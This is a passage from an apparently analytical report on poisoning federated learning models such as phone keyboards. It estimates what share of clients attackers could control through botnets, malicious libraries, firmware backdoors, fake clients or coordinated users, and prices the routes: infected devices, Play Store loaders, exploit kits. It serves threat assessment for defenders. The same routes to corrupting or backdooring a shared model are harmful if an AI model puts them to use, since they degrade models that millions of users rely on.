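Midnight Mimosa's thousands of phones would be well below 0.001%. At the high end, Agent Smith's 1% is more than twice the share of devices on which Google found any harmful app in 2018. The two figures measure different things, because Check Point counted every device that Agent Smith had infected, whereas Google's rate covers devices where a scan still finds a harmful app.

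An attacker needs to control the devices at the same time, or at least during the same training run, and 0.1% of 2.5 billion devices is 2.5 million. CopyCat would have reached 2.5 million if 18% of its victims were infected at the same time, HummingBad if 25% were, and Agent Smith if 10% were. All three therefore probably exceeded 0.1% at their peaks, if Check Point's counts are about right. But Check Point sells protection against mobile malware, and Cheetah Mobile's lower figure would reduce HummingBad's share to about 0.07%.

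These campaigns are evidence against the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for large services. CopyCat's rooted phones alone were at least 0.32% of all Android devices, more than thirty times the 0.01% limit for model poisoning. But CopyCat is a decade old, and Android's security has improved since, so an operator today would struggle to root millions of phones through ordinary downloads. Malware in the firmware avoids that difficulty, and if the criminals' claim of 8.9 million devices were true, it would also exceed both limits.

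The TV-box shares need more caution. Google describes the BADBOX 2.0 devices as uncertified products without its security protections. If Google's total of three billion counts only devices with its services, it excludes most of the botnet, and 0.33% is a ratio between two largely separate groups of devices.

### How many could have trained a phone model?

Only devices in a model's task population count toward an operator's share of that population. If 1% of XCPE's 1.3 million boxes ran an app that trains a model on 100 million clients, the operator would control 13,000 of those clients, or 0.013%.

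| Fraction of XCPE boxes in the population | Clients | Share of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 13,000 | 0.013% |
| 7.7% | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| all | 1.3 million | 1.3% |

For a phone keyboard, even 1% may be too high an estimate, since Google's older training system accepted only certain phones and people type little on a television. A voice assistant that trained on televisions as well as phones would be more exposed, because many of the infected boxes could take part in training.

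The results by country are similar. The United Kingdom had between 26,000 and 42,000 infected XCPE boxes, and the population for Gboard's British English model was about 2.38 million phones. If 1% of the boxes had somehow taken part, they would have made up 0.011% to 0.018% of the clients.

The share of a population that an operator controls depends heavily on the type of device. Nearly a quarter of the roughly 1.6 million devices infected by Vo1d, an earlier TV-box botnet, were in Brazil, according to SecurityWeek. That is almost 400,000 devices. The population for Gboard's Brazilian Portuguese model was 16.6 million phones, so an operator with the same number of eligible phones would have controlled about 2.4% of it. With TV boxes, the operator would have controlled 0.024% if 1% of them took part, and nothing if the server accepted only phones.

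If phone malware were spread evenly across all Android devices, a campaign the size of Agent Smith would control about a million clients in a population of 100 million, and the phones that CopyCat rooted would account for at least 320,000.

The real shares would probably have been smaller, because these campaigns reached many phones that were unsuitable for training. About 90% of HummingBad's victims ran Jelly Bean or KitKat, Android versions that were already old in 2016, and CopyCat's exploits worked only on Android 5 and earlier. Many such phones would have had less than the 2 gigabytes of memory that Google later required. Federated learning was also new in 2016, so neither operator had a large keyboard model to attack.

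An operator of TV boxes could still help an attacker add fake clients. XCPE, BADBOX 2.0 and Kimwolf all provided home internet connections for proxy services, and emulated phones could use those connections to appear to come from households in many countries. A server that blocks fake clients by IP address would then have trouble telling the emulated phones from real users, though each would still need to pass attestation.

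## What does a controlled phone cost, and what share does a budget buy?

Two published estimates put the cost of a malicious client at about $25 for an attacker who buys his own phones and about $100 for one who pays criminals for access to devices they have already infected. Plausible changes to the assumptions behind the higher estimate give anything from $2 to $1,000 per client. At the $25 and $100 estimates, a malicious share of 0.01% in a population of 100 million phones would cost $250,000 to $1 million, and a share of 20% would cost $625 million to $2 billion.

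### Buying phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, but they cite no source for this price. At that price, 10,000 phones would cost $250,000. A model poisoner would then have to root them. If one technician could root 50 phones a day, the job would take 200 working days.

Phones this cheap may also lack the memory or software a model requires. If qualifying phones cost $100 each, 10,000 of them would cost $1 million.

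Because of attestation, the real price of a phone also depends on the type of attack. A data poisoner's unmodified phones pass the check, but a model poisoner has to hide that the phones are rooted. If the server rejected nine out of ten rooted phones, each accepted phone would cost the attacker $250.

Bought phones enlarge the population, as fake clients do. To hold a share M of a population that started with N phones, the attacker has to add

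F = N · M / (1 − M)

With 100 million honest users, the correction is negligible for a 0.01% share, which takes 10,001 phones instead of 10,000. A 20% share takes 25 million phones instead of 20 million, and a 50% share takes 100 million instead of 50 million.

He also has to house the phones and keep them charged and online. If power, internet access and space came to $1 per phone per month, 10,000 phones would cost $10,000 a month and 25 million would cost $25 million. But he owns the phones outright, so he can use them against one model after another and then sell them.

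### Paying for infected devices

Criminals have sold access to infected computers for many years. Between August 2010 and February 2011, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four services that installed customers' malware on other people's PCs, as they report in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*. Such services then charged $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and the United Kingdom. In the cheapest regions, mainly in Asia, they charged $7 to $8 per thousand, or less than one cent per computer.

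These prices are too old to apply to phones today, and they were for a different kind of device, but two features of that market would matter to a poisoner. Customers could choose which countries the devices were in, so they did not have to pay for devices they couldn't use. They did not get exclusive control, because Caballero and colleagues saw the services install several customers' programs on the same computer. Each additional program made it more likely that the owner would notice and remove them all.

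A similar market now exists for Android. *Renting Android Malware Is Getting Easier and Cheaper* (Kelley, 2025) describes sellers who offer infected devices individually or by the thousand and charge more for devices in the United States and Western Europe than in poorer regions. Kelley writes that a few hundred or a few thousand dollars buys access to hundreds of devices, which implies very roughly $1 to $10 each. He works for iVerify, which sells protection against mobile malware. His figures are asking prices from advertisements, and some buyers may pay less or receive nothing for their money.

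A phone bought this way is more useful for data poisoning than for model poisoning, which requires rarer and probably more expensive access.

### How $1 becomes $100

The $100 estimate comes from Mozaffari and colleagues, who wanted to compare the cost of compromised clients with the cost of fake ones. Their example is a model that predicts traffic from roadside camera images. They assume that an attacker can buy control of an infected camera or router for $1, and that 1% of these devices run the target application.

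They also assume that the seller doesn't know which applications run on which devices. The attacker therefore has to buy 100 devices to get one that takes part in the training, and he discards the other 99. If c is the price of an infected device and p is the fraction of devices that belong to the task population, then

cost per useful client = c / p

which is $1 / 0.01, or $100. An attack with 100 compromised clients requires 10,000 infected devices and costs $10,000.

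A fake client costs only $1 in the same model, because the attacker can install the application on any infected device he buys and supply invented data. One hundred fake clients cost $100. To get three compromised clients and 97 fake ones, he buys 300 infected devices for $300. Three of them already run the application, and he expects to learn from their data what genuine images look like. He installs the application on 97 of the rest.

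The $1 and the 1% both concern internet-connected cameras and routers, and neither is a measurement. A phone may cost more because it holds bank logins and private messages. The fraction p could also be much higher for a popular phone app than for specialised traffic software. For example, Gboard's 1.3 billion monthly users are equivalent to more than 40% of the three billion active Android devices Google reported in 2021, although only some of these users would be in any one model's population.

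The assumption that sellers don't know what is on their devices is also doubtful for phones. Help Net Security reports that the Midnight Mimosa malware collects a list of the apps installed on each phone. An operator with such lists could sell only the phones that have a particular app. The operator would probably charge more per phone, but the buyer would not have to buy 100 phones to get one with the app.

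The $1 price for a fake client is uncertain. Emulated phones could cost much less, but a server with working attestation would reject them.

### Getting malware into an app store

An attacker who can't buy enough infected phones could pay to infect new ones. Kaspersky's *Overview of Google Play threats sold on the dark web* examined offers that criminals posted on nine forums between 2019 and 2023. The most common product was a loader, a program that adds malicious code to an app on Google Play. Loaders cost $2,000 to $20,000, averaging $6,975. A stolen or fraudulently registered developer account cost another $60 to $200.

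Sellers most often promised to add the code to an app with at least 5,000 downloads. If all 5,000 users' phones were infected, the average loader would cost about $1.40 per phone. The real cost would be higher because many loaders need the user to approve installing another program and then grant it access to parts of the phone. If one user in ten agreed, the cost would be about $14 per phone.

Sellers also offered to attract more users through ordinary online advertising, at $0.10 to $1 per installation and $0.50 on average. That price is for a download of an app that may still be harmless, so it can't be compared directly with the price of an infected phone.

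Suppose an attacker pays $0.50 per download, one download in ten yields a usable phone, and half of those phones belong to the task population. Each useful client then costs $10, so a 0.1% share of a population of 100 million would cost $1 million. The loader and the account would add less than 1% to that total. The one-in-ten and one-half rates are illustrative. The malware could corrupt data but probably not forge updates.

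Criminals were still using advertisements to promote fraudulent apps on app stores in 2026. CERT Polska's *Inside a multi stage toll fraud operation targeting Poland* (2026) linked 17 apps on Google Play to one operation, which promoted them through at least 852 advertisements on Meta's services. Two of the advertisements falsely warned Polish users that their PDF app had expired. The apps made money through premium text messages and charges to victims' phone bills. A poisoner could use similar advertising to concentrate victims in one language group, which would raise p and lower the cost of each useful client.

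Prices may have risen since Kaspersky's study because stores have improved their checks. Kaspersky found criminals complaining that it had become much harder to get malicious apps into official stores. Google also removes such apps when it finds them, so an attacker has limited time to recover the cost of a loader.

### Exploits

A model poisoner could gain the control he needs with an exploit chain, a series of attacks on different weaknesses that together defeat the phone's protections. The most valuable chains use zero-days, weaknesses for which the manufacturer has no fix yet. Kelley calls Android zero-days expensive without giving a price, and says that criminals usually sell them in more exclusive circles. Many older exploits are cheap and still work on phones whose owners haven't installed updates. One kit for infecting misconfigured devices, mainly televisions and older or rooted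 phones, cost $600 to $750.

An exploit chain has a fixed price, so the cost per phone depends on how many phones the attacker can use it on. For example, a $1 million chain would add $100 per phone if used on 10,000 phones, but $1 per phone if used on a million. Widespread use makes discovery more likely, though, and the chain loses much of its value once the manufacturer distributes a fix.

AI systems that find software flaws could raise or lower the price of a zero-day exploit chain. Attackers could use them to find new flaws more cheaply, but manufacturers can also use them to fix flaws earlier, which would leave fewer to exploit. Either change would matter little to a data poisoner, who doesn't need such exploits.

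The table lists the prices by route.

| What the attacker pays for | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap phone, before rooting | about $25 | 2021 | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| An infected PC in the most expensive countries | $0.10 to $0.18 | 2010 to 2011 | Caballero and colleagues |
| An infected PC in the cheapest regions | less than $0.01 | 2010 to 2011 | Caballero and colleagues |
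| An infected Android device, bought in bulk | very roughly $1 to $10 | 2025 | implied by Kelley |
| An infected camera or router | $1, by assumption | 2024 | Mozaffari and colleagues |
| A loader for Google Play | $2,000 to $20,000 | 2019 to 2023 | Kaspersky |
| One download of an app through advertising | $0.10 to $1 | 2019 to 2023 | Kaspersky |
| An exploit kit for misconfigured devices | $600 to $750 | 2025 | Kelley |

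### Running costs

After gaining access to the phones, the attacker has to maintain that access. Caballero and colleagues found that malware authors changed the form of their programs every 11 days on average to evade antivirus software. In Kaspersky's study, disguising one Android program cost about $30 to $50. Doing so every 11 days at $50 each time would cost about $1,700 a year.

Ready-made Android malware is also cheap. Kelley found kits from $300 a month, some of which included tools for evading antivirus software. The Hacker News (2025) reported another that cost $500 a month or $4,500 a year. Renting software to manage a botnet cost $2,200 to $3,500. Criminals built these products mainly for theft and spying, so a model poisoner would have to add everything specific to federated learning.

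Some ways of evading Google's malware scanner may be useless for poisoning. ThaiCERT's *ToxicPanda 2.0 Malware Uses VPN Permissions to Block Google Play* (2026) describes banking malware that can block an infected phone from reaching Google Play and related services, which may stop Google's scanner from working properly. But Android's attestation also relies on Google's services, so a phone that can't reach them may fail the check that lets it take part in training.

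Engineers are likely to be the largest running cost of a small model-poisoning attack, because the attacker has to keep up with changes to the app and its training tasks. Four engineers at $150,000 a year each would cost $600,000 a year, which is $60 per client in an attack with 10,000 clients and three cents per client in one with 20 million.

A data poisoner avoids most of this expense. His costs rise only if an update changes which data the app records or uses.

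The attacker may also have to replace phones during the attack. The Japanese training run, for example, lasted 38 days. If each phone cost $100 and each infection lasted a week, he would have to buy more than five phones in succession, for more than $500, to keep one client active throughout. In Google's newer system, he might need to buy each phone only once.

### The budget for 100 million phones

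The next table shows how many clients an attacker would need in a population of 100 million and what they would cost at the two published estimates. It leaves out running costs.

| Malicious share M | Compromised clients | Cost at $100 each | Bought phones | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $1 million | 10,001 | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | $10 million | 100,100 | $2.5 million |
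| 1% | 1 million | $100 million | 1.01 million | $25 million |
| 10% | 10 million | $1 billion | 11.1 million | $278 million |
| 20% | 20 million | $2 billion | 25 million | $625 million |
| 50% | 50 million | $5 billion | 100 million | $2.5 billion |

A criminal group or a medium-sized company could afford to control 0.01% of the phones, while controlling 20% would strain even a government's budget. Anyone who assumes 20% in a population this large therefore has to explain who would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to degrade a phone keyboard.

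Cost supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' objection to shares such as 25% better than it supports their proposed limits of 0.1% and 0.01%. In a population of one billion, reaching 25% would take about 333 million bought phones and $8.3 billion, which makes their objection convincing. But 0.1% would cost about $25 million and 1% about $250 million. A large state could afford either, although shipping and running the 10 million phones needed for 1% in secret would be difficult.

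Small populations are much cheaper. The next table shows what $1 million would buy in populations of different sizes, before running costs.

| Task population | Phones | Share from 10,000 compromised clients at $100 | Share from 40,000 bought phones at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100 million | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Japanese | 35.5 million | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| English, United States | 13 million | 0.08% | 0.31% |
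| English, United Kingdom | 2.38 million | 0.42% | 1.7% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 1.2% | 4.6% |

An attacker would have to add about 207,500 phones to control 20% of the phones in the European Portuguese population. This would cost about $5.2 million, which a large company or a state could afford. The attacker would also have to make the phones appear to be in Portugal, and an operator might notice if the number of phones suddenly grew by a quarter.

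### Changing the inputs

The $100 estimate varies widely with the price of an infected device and the fraction of devices in the task population. The next table shows five combinations for a population of 100 million.

| Price per infected device | Fraction in the task population | Cost per useful client | Budget for 0.01% | Budget for 20% | Devices to buy for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% | $100 | $1 million | $2 billion | 2 billion |
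| $1 | 10% | $10 | $100,000 | $200 million | 200 million |
| $1 | 50% | $2 | $20,000 | $40 million | 40 million |
| $10 | 1% | $1,000 | $10 million | $20 billion | 2 billion |
| $10 | 50% | $20 | $200,000 | $400 million | 40 million |

Nobody could supply enough phones to reach 20%, which would cost $40 million at the cheapest row's price. It would take 40 million infected devices, half of them in one task population, and that is more than Agent Smith, the largest phone campaign in the previous section, reached. At the 0.45% infection rate that Google measured in 2018, a population of 100 million would contain about 450,000 phones with a harmful app, so a buyer who acquired all of them, from every operator, would hold 0.45% of the population. A larger share would require new infections or additional phones, whatever the price of existing ones.

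The original assumptions lead to the same problem. If only 1% of infected devices are useful, an attacker who wants 20 million clients has to buy two billion devices, about two thirds of all active Android devices in 2021. Even 10,000 clients would require a million infected devices, not far below the size of the XCPE botnet. The $2 billion figure shows that 20% is unrealistic, but no existing market is large enough for an attacker to spend that sum.

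An attacker who buys devices at random worldwide gets about the same share of every model's population. At $1 each, 0.01% of three billion devices would cost $300,000, whichever model he attacked.

Attackers can compromise a share of a small population far more cheaply if they can choose which country's infected phones they buy. For the European Portuguese model, a share of 0.01% is 83 phones. If half of the infected phones sold as Portuguese belonged to that population, the attacker would need to buy 166 of them, for $166 at $1 each or $1,660 at $10. These prices apply only while suitable phones remain for sale, and at a 0.45% infection rate the population would contain about 3,700 infected phones.

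### Do unit costs fall or rise with scale?

Some costs per phone fall as an attack grows, because loaders, exploits and engineers cost about the same however many phones the attacker controls. Sellers also discount large orders. In Kaspersky's study, one seller charged about $30 to disguise a single file but $440 for 50, or less than $9 each.

An attacker who finds a new weakness can compromise another million devices at almost no cost. According to CyberScoop, the Kimwolf botnet grew to more than two million devices within weeks after its operators learned how to abuse proxy services. Chris Formosa, a security engineer at Lumen Technologies, said that no other botnet operator had been able to reach those devices. A manufacturer that installs malware at the factory pays even less per device, because its customers pay for the hardware.

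Other costs per phone rise as an attacker acquires more phones. He uses up the cheapest infected phones first, then has to pay for phones in more expensive countries or persuade more cautious users to install his app. Buying millions of $25 phones would also push up their price.

Large orders also attract attention. Kaspersky notes that sellers sometimes auction a limited number of loaders, because tools that few people use are less likely to be discovered and buyers will compete for them. Access to a large botnet may also carry a premium. Bitdefender told Help Net Security that operators who rent out botnets for flooding websites can charge more for larger ones.

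The cost per phone probably falls as an attacker spreads his fixed costs over the first thousands of phones, then rises as suitable phones become scarce. When it starts to rise depends on the population. For a small language group, it could be after a few hundred infected phones.

### What else the phones could earn

Buying phones or access is only part of the cost, because the attacker also gives up money he could make by using the same phones for something else. Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest that an attacker with enough control could change the app on the hijacked phones to imitate the effect of a corrupted model. That would be easier than poisoning the model, but it would affect only the phones he controls, whereas a poisoned model would reach everyone who uses it.

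Residential proxy prices give a rough idea of what a device can earn. Hackread reports that Kimwolf's operators rented out their victims' internet connections for as little as $0.20 per gigabyte and also earned a fee for each app they secretly installed. TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* reports that a proxy company selling access to Kimwolf's devices charged $0.30 per gigabyte. A device relaying one gigabyte a day at $0.20 would bring in $73 a year. The real average may be much lower, since operators may not find customers for that much traffic and may have to share the revenue with resellers.

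Theft could earn more per phone, but less evenly. The banking malware that ThaiCERT describes targets 349 financial apps. If a thief took $500 from one victim in a hundred, he would earn an average of $5 per phone. Access to these phones would be worth less after he emptied the accounts, which helps explain why someone might sell it for a few dollars per phone.

Low market prices are evidence that the opportunity cost is modest. An operator who expected to lose $100 by letting another customer use an infected phone would not sell access for $1 or $10. Operators can charge so little because they often keep control of the phone and continue to earn from it, as Google Threat Intelligence Group found with Videostrong.

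A botnet operator could likewise add poisoning to an existing business. Training runs when a phone is idle and charging, so it would hardly interfere with selling proxy traffic. The main cost would come from a greater risk of discovery. A device that earned $0.20 a day and would otherwise stay infected for another 180 days would be worth $36 to the operator. If poisoning raised the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, the expected cost would be $3.60 per device, or $36,000 for 10,000 devices. That is far below the $1 million in the earlier calculation because the operator already has the devices.

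The strongest economic argument against poisoning is that it offers no obvious way to make money. Advertising fraud and proxy traffic pay from the first day, and the operator can measure the income. A poisoner earns nothing from making a keyboard suggest slightly worse words, and he may wait weeks to learn whether the attack worked.

Poisoning therefore makes sense mainly for someone who gains from the corrupted model itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a competitor might want to make a rival's service slightly worse. The competitor could afford the attack, but it would risk prosecution and its reputation for a small advantage. A government might want a keyboard to favour certain political phrases, and a fraudster might want it to recommend a particular website. If controlling 0.01% of phones is enough to change what the model suggests, spending $1 million to attack a model with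 100 million users costs them one cent per user. If they needed 20% of phones, the cost would be about $6 to $20 per user, and buying advertisements would probably be cheaper.

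## When could an attacker hold several percent of the clients?

The cost estimates assume that an attacker pays for each phone. He could avoid this by supplying something many clients use, such as their phones, the system software or part of an app's code. Several percent of clients are also easier to compromise if the devices are poorly protected, the app is small or the users cooperate. Criminals have used some of these methods, but to spy and commit fraud, not to poison a shared model.

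### App insiders

Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that an "app insider" might control a double-digit percentage of clients. They set this case aside, arguing that such a person could probably control the training server too. Poisoning research normally assumes an honest server, and an attacker who runs the server can change the model directly.

The argument is convincing when one company writes the app and runs the server. A developer who could slip code into a keyboard's next release could change everyone's suggestions without poisoning the model. But even such a company can deny server access to the engineers who edit the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues say only that server control is likely, and cite no case of an insider attack.

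The argument doesn't work for outside suppliers, who can reach many clients but have no role in running the server. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention compromising a popular app or code library as a way to build a botnet, but they don't discuss how large a share of one app's users this could give an attacker.

### Phone makers and firmware suppliers

An attacker who controlled a phone maker's system software could hold that maker's share of the task population, without any access to Google's server. Samsung, for example, makes about a quarter of active smartphones other than iPhones, so control of its software could give an attacker roughly 25% of the clients of a typical model trained on Android phones. Control of the software of a maker with 4% of the phones would still give him 4% of the clients.

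The attacker would need to add code to the software that the phone's maker signs and installs. Attestation might not stop this, because the phone would still be running its maker's signed software. The closest known case is Videostrong, which Google Threat Intelligence Group says built the XCPE backdoor into its own set-top boxes. No major phone maker is known to have done the same, and one that did would risk its whole business.

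A firmware supplier could put malware on phones without the manufacturer's knowledge. The security company Sophos describes Keenadu, a backdoor that posed as code from the chipmaker MediaTek. Kaspersky concluded that someone had added it while the firmware was being built. Keenadu altered a system library that all Android apps rely on, so a copy of the malware runs inside every app on an infected phone. An attacker could use this access to change a training program and poison the model.

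A supplier that sells to several brands could in principle reach more phones than any one of them, but the evidence so far points to shares below several percent. The largest figure for preinstalled phone malware, the criminals' own claim of 8.9 million devices, is about 0.3% of Android devices. Triada.ag, a preinstalled backdoor, was the most frequently detected mobile malware in early 2026, according to TechNadu's *Q1 2026 Android Threat Landscape*, but that ranking doesn't show how many phones had it or whether one operator controlled them.

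### Code libraries

Most apps include libraries from other companies, for example to show advertisements or send notifications. Google's *SDK Runtime overview* explains that Android runs a library inside the host app's sandbox, with the app's permissions and access to its memory and storage. If the host app trains a shared model, a malicious library could therefore change the training data and perhaps the update itself, without rooting the phone. Attestation would probably accept the result, because the phone is genuine and the developer has signed the app, including the library.

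Google built the SDK Runtime, a separate environment that would have given libraries their own memory and limited permissions. But in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) announced that Google would retire it and several related technologies, partly because few developers had adopted them.

Malicious libraries have reached millions of people. Doctor Web's *Android apps containing SpinOk module with spyware features installed over 421,000,000 times* (2023) describes a marketing library that could copy files from a phone and replace its clipboard contents. TechRadar's *This dangerous new Android malware has infiltrated apps* reports on Goldoson, a library that collected location data and lists of installed apps. TechRadar's *Dangerous new Android malware infects 11 million devices* covers another malicious library, which Kaspersky found in a photo editor and a browser.

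XcodeGhost worked similarly, but the attackers tampered with the tool that developers use to build iPhone apps. Vice obtained the size of the attack from Apple emails that became public during a trial.

| Case | What the attackers altered or supplied | Apps affected | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpinOk | marketing library | 101 | at least 421 million downloads |
| XcodeGhost | developer tool | over 2,500 | 128 million customers, 203 million downloads |
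| Goldoson | library | 60 | 100 million installs |
| Library found by Kaspersky | library | 2 | over 11 million downloads |

Download counts overstate the number of people affected. Apple's figures imply about 1.6 downloads per customer. At the same ratio, SpinOk's apps would have reached about 265 million people, equivalent to almost 9% of three billion Android devices. Fewer people had the malicious code at any one time, because some had deleted the apps and some apps contained SpinOk only in certain versions.

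Even if SpinOk had been on 9% of all Android devices, its operators would not have controlled 9% of Gboard's clients. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes how Android isolates apps from one another, which keeps a library in a video editor from reaching a keyboard's training program. SpinOk might have had a small indirect influence on Gboard's training by replacing text that users copied and then pasted elsewhere.

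The share therefore depends mainly on whether the app that trains the model contains the library. If it does, the attacker could control every client with an affected version; otherwise, he has almost no influence. Zapya, a file-sharing app with at least 100 million installs, contained SpinOk from version 6.3.3 to version 6.4. If Zapya had trained a shared model and 30% of its active users had run those versions, the library's operators could have controlled 30% of the clients. If more than half had run them, no aggregation rule could have reliably protected the model.

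This case is the clearest exception to the app-insider argument, because the library's author would have had no access to Zapya's servers. The attack would have ended as users updated, since Zapya's next version, 6.4.1, no longer contained the module. An operator can prevent such an attack by isolating the training program from outside code.

#### Going beyond the host app

Attackers can sometimes break out of the host app, but they then control fewer phones. *"NoVoice" malware found on Google Play infected 2.3 million devices* describes malware in more than 50 apps that tried to gain root access through flaws in older versions of Android. Even if it had succeeded on all 2.3 million infected phones, it would have controlled less than 0.1% of Android devices.

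Microsoft (2026) found a flaw in EngageSDK, a notification library, that exposed apps with more than 50 million installs. Another app on the same phone could send a crafted message and gain lasting permission to read and change the vulnerable app's private files. A data poisoner could have used this to alter stored training examples.

However, an attacker could have controlled only those exposed phones that also had his own malicious app installed. If 0.1% of the vulnerable app's users had installed the malicious app, he could have reached at most 0.1% of the clients. Microsoft knew of no attack that used the flaw. The library's developer fixed it in November 2025, about seven months after Microsoft reported it.

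### TV boxes, cameras and routers

The large botnets of TV boxes could supply many of the clients for a model that trains on televisions, though they pose little threat to a phone keyboard. Suppose a streaming app trained a recommendation model on 20 million TV boxes, and half of the 1.3 million boxes in XCPE ran the app. The botnet's operator would control 650,000 clients, or 3.25%. If the model trained on only five million boxes, the same 650,000 would be 13%. If a maker like Videostrong sold every box in the population, it could control them all.

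Mozaffari and colleagues describe a similar risk for traffic cameras and routers. They think it highly probable that such devices already belong to a botnet, but they give no infection rate. Their traffic-prediction model is a hypothetical example.

A city with 10,000 identical cameras would be an attractive target, because one vulnerability might let an attacker compromise all of them. The attacker would need only 500 to hold 5% of the clients. But the attacker's share of clients could be lower than the general infection rate for cameras. Mozaffari and colleagues note that many cameras may lack the updates needed to run the target application, and neglected cameras are probably also the most likely to be infected.

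### Small apps with weak sign-up checks

Creating fake clients is the cheapest way to reach several percent when a server accepts any device or account that registers. In an app with 10,000 genuine clients, an attacker would need 526 fake ones for a share of 5%. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a fake client costs $1, so these would cost $526. Compromising 500 of the genuine clients would give the same share but cost $50,000 at $100 each. Mozaffari and colleagues mention two possible settings, poorly protected platforms and models trained on the users of a social network that already has many fake accounts. Rate limits and identity checks would raise the cost, but a small developer may not have them.

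### Users who coordinate

An attacker doesn't need to break into phones if their owners agree to supply misleading data. These owners might be drivers who want a delivery platform to treat them better, or supporters of a political campaign who want a keyboard to suggest its slogan. Attestation would not detect them, just as it would not detect a content farm.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large such a group must be. In one strategy, members add an unusual signal to their data and pair it with a chosen answer, so that the model learns to give that answer whenever the signal is present. This is technically much like a backdoor, although Hardt and colleagues regard the users as pursuing legitimate interests, not as attackers.

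The required share depends on how rare the signal is. Let ξ be the fraction of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and S the success rate the group wants. If the company's model is the best possible classifier for its data, a share of

ξ / (1 − S + ξ)

is enough even when ordinary data strongly favours a different answer. For a success rate of 90%, the results are:

| Ordinary data that contains the signal | Share of users that is enough |
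|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on almost 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to label CVs with ten computing skills. Fewer than 100 altered CVs, or about 0.3% of the total, gave almost perfect success when members could change both the CV and its label. Members needed a few hundred if they could change only the text of the CV.

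The result shows how few participants a group needs, but not how many it could recruit. A group could succeed in this experiment with far less than several percent of the clients. For Gboard's US English model, 5% of the population would be 650,000 people. On a platform with 30,000 workers, 5% would be 1,500 people, which a union or a popular online forum might plausibly organise.

#### From a central dataset to federated learning

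The company in this experiment trained on all the CVs together, so the result may not carry over to federated learning. The server there may never select some members' phones, and it can limit how much each phone contributes. On the other hand, keyboard users can choose both the signal and the answer in a training example by repeatedly typing an invented phrase followed by a product name.

Differential privacy could make the task harder. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action in models trained with it. The paper also notes free-riding, in which people leave the work to others because they will benefit anyway.

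*Power to the Clients* (2025) deals directly with federated learning. It considers clients that work together to make the model serve their own aims, without necessarily reducing its overall accuracy. But these clients try to erase everyone else's contribution, which is much more ambitious than typing misleading text.

Poor coordination can cancel out the advantage of a large group. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that a group did worse than one half its size when its members followed the plan with four times as much noise. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) points out that real movements often split into groups with different sizes, strategies and goals. The total number of protesting users may therefore overstate how many send the model the same signal.

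People sometimes work together to influence algorithms. Hardt and colleagues cite social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts so that the platform would not promote the originals. Such examples make coordinated data poisoning plausible, but they don't show that several percent of a large app's users would take part.

### Plausible shares by type of deployment

The table gives rough upper limits on M for an attacker who succeeds, not the average risk an operator faces. Entries marked "judgement" rest on incomplete evidence, and the calculated ones depend on assumptions about the population.

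| Deployment and attacker | Plausible order of magnitude of M | Closest known case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large phone app, data poisoning through ordinary malware | 0.1%, perhaps 1% in an exceptional campaign | Agent Smith | judgement, from device counts |
| Large phone app, model poisoning through ordinary malware | 0.01% on recent phones | CopyCat, on older phones | judgement |
| One language group, with infections concentrated there | 0.1% to 1% | Agent Smith's victims in India | judgement |
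| Android app, attacker controls a phone maker's software | 1% to 10% or more | Videostrong, for TV boxes | calculation from market shares |
| Android app, attacker controls a firmware component | 0.1%, higher where the affected brands are popular | Keenadu | judgement |
| Phone app that contains a malicious library | 10% to nearly 100% | SpinOk, used for spying | judgement, from how Android runs libraries |
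| Model trained on TV boxes | 1% to 10% | XCPE, used for fraud | judgement |
| Model trained on cameras or routers | 1% to 10% | hypothetical example only | judgement |
| Small app that accepts unverified clients | 10% or more | simulations only | calculation from an assumed price |
| Coordinated users of a large app | below 0.1% | attempts to influence social media | judgement |
| Coordinated users of a small work platform | 1% to 10% | experiment on freelancers' CVs | judgement |
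| App insider | nearly 100%, probably with server access | none cited by Shejwalkar and colleagues | judgement |

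## What do poisoning attacks achieve at realistic shares?

If the server limits the size of each update, untargeted attacks reduce accuracy by about one percentage point or less at the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical (0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning). Plain averaging is much less safe than their results suggest, because one forged update can ruin the model and a large service would probably select a compromised client within the first few rounds. Some backdoors succeed when 1% to 10% of clients are malicious, but it is less clear how well they work at lower shares.

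### The main experiments

Companies don't publish the data on their users' phones, so Shejwalkar and colleagues divided three public datasets among simulated clients.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Average examples per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | recognise handwritten letters and digits (62 classes) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | about 20 |
| CIFAR10 | recognise objects in small photographs (10 classes) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 50 |
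| Purchase | sort shopping records (100 classes) | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | about 37 |

FEMNIST contains the handwriting of 3,400 people, and the experimenters split each person's examples into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. In two of the datasets, clients have fewer examples than the 50 to 1,000 that the experimenters consider practical. This probably matters little, since they found no clear effect when they varied the amount of honest data.

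Their data poisoner mislabels examples in one of two ways. He either swaps the labels by a fixed rule, as Yin and colleagues did with handwritten digits, or trains his own approximation of the shared model and gives each example the label to which his model assigns the lowest probability. More mislabelled examples produce a larger and more harmful update, so he also adds noisy copies of his examples.

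The model poisoner adjusts the shared model's parameters to increase its error on genuine data, then scales the resulting update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule allows. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested three earlier model-poisoning attacks.

They measured the damage by attack impact:

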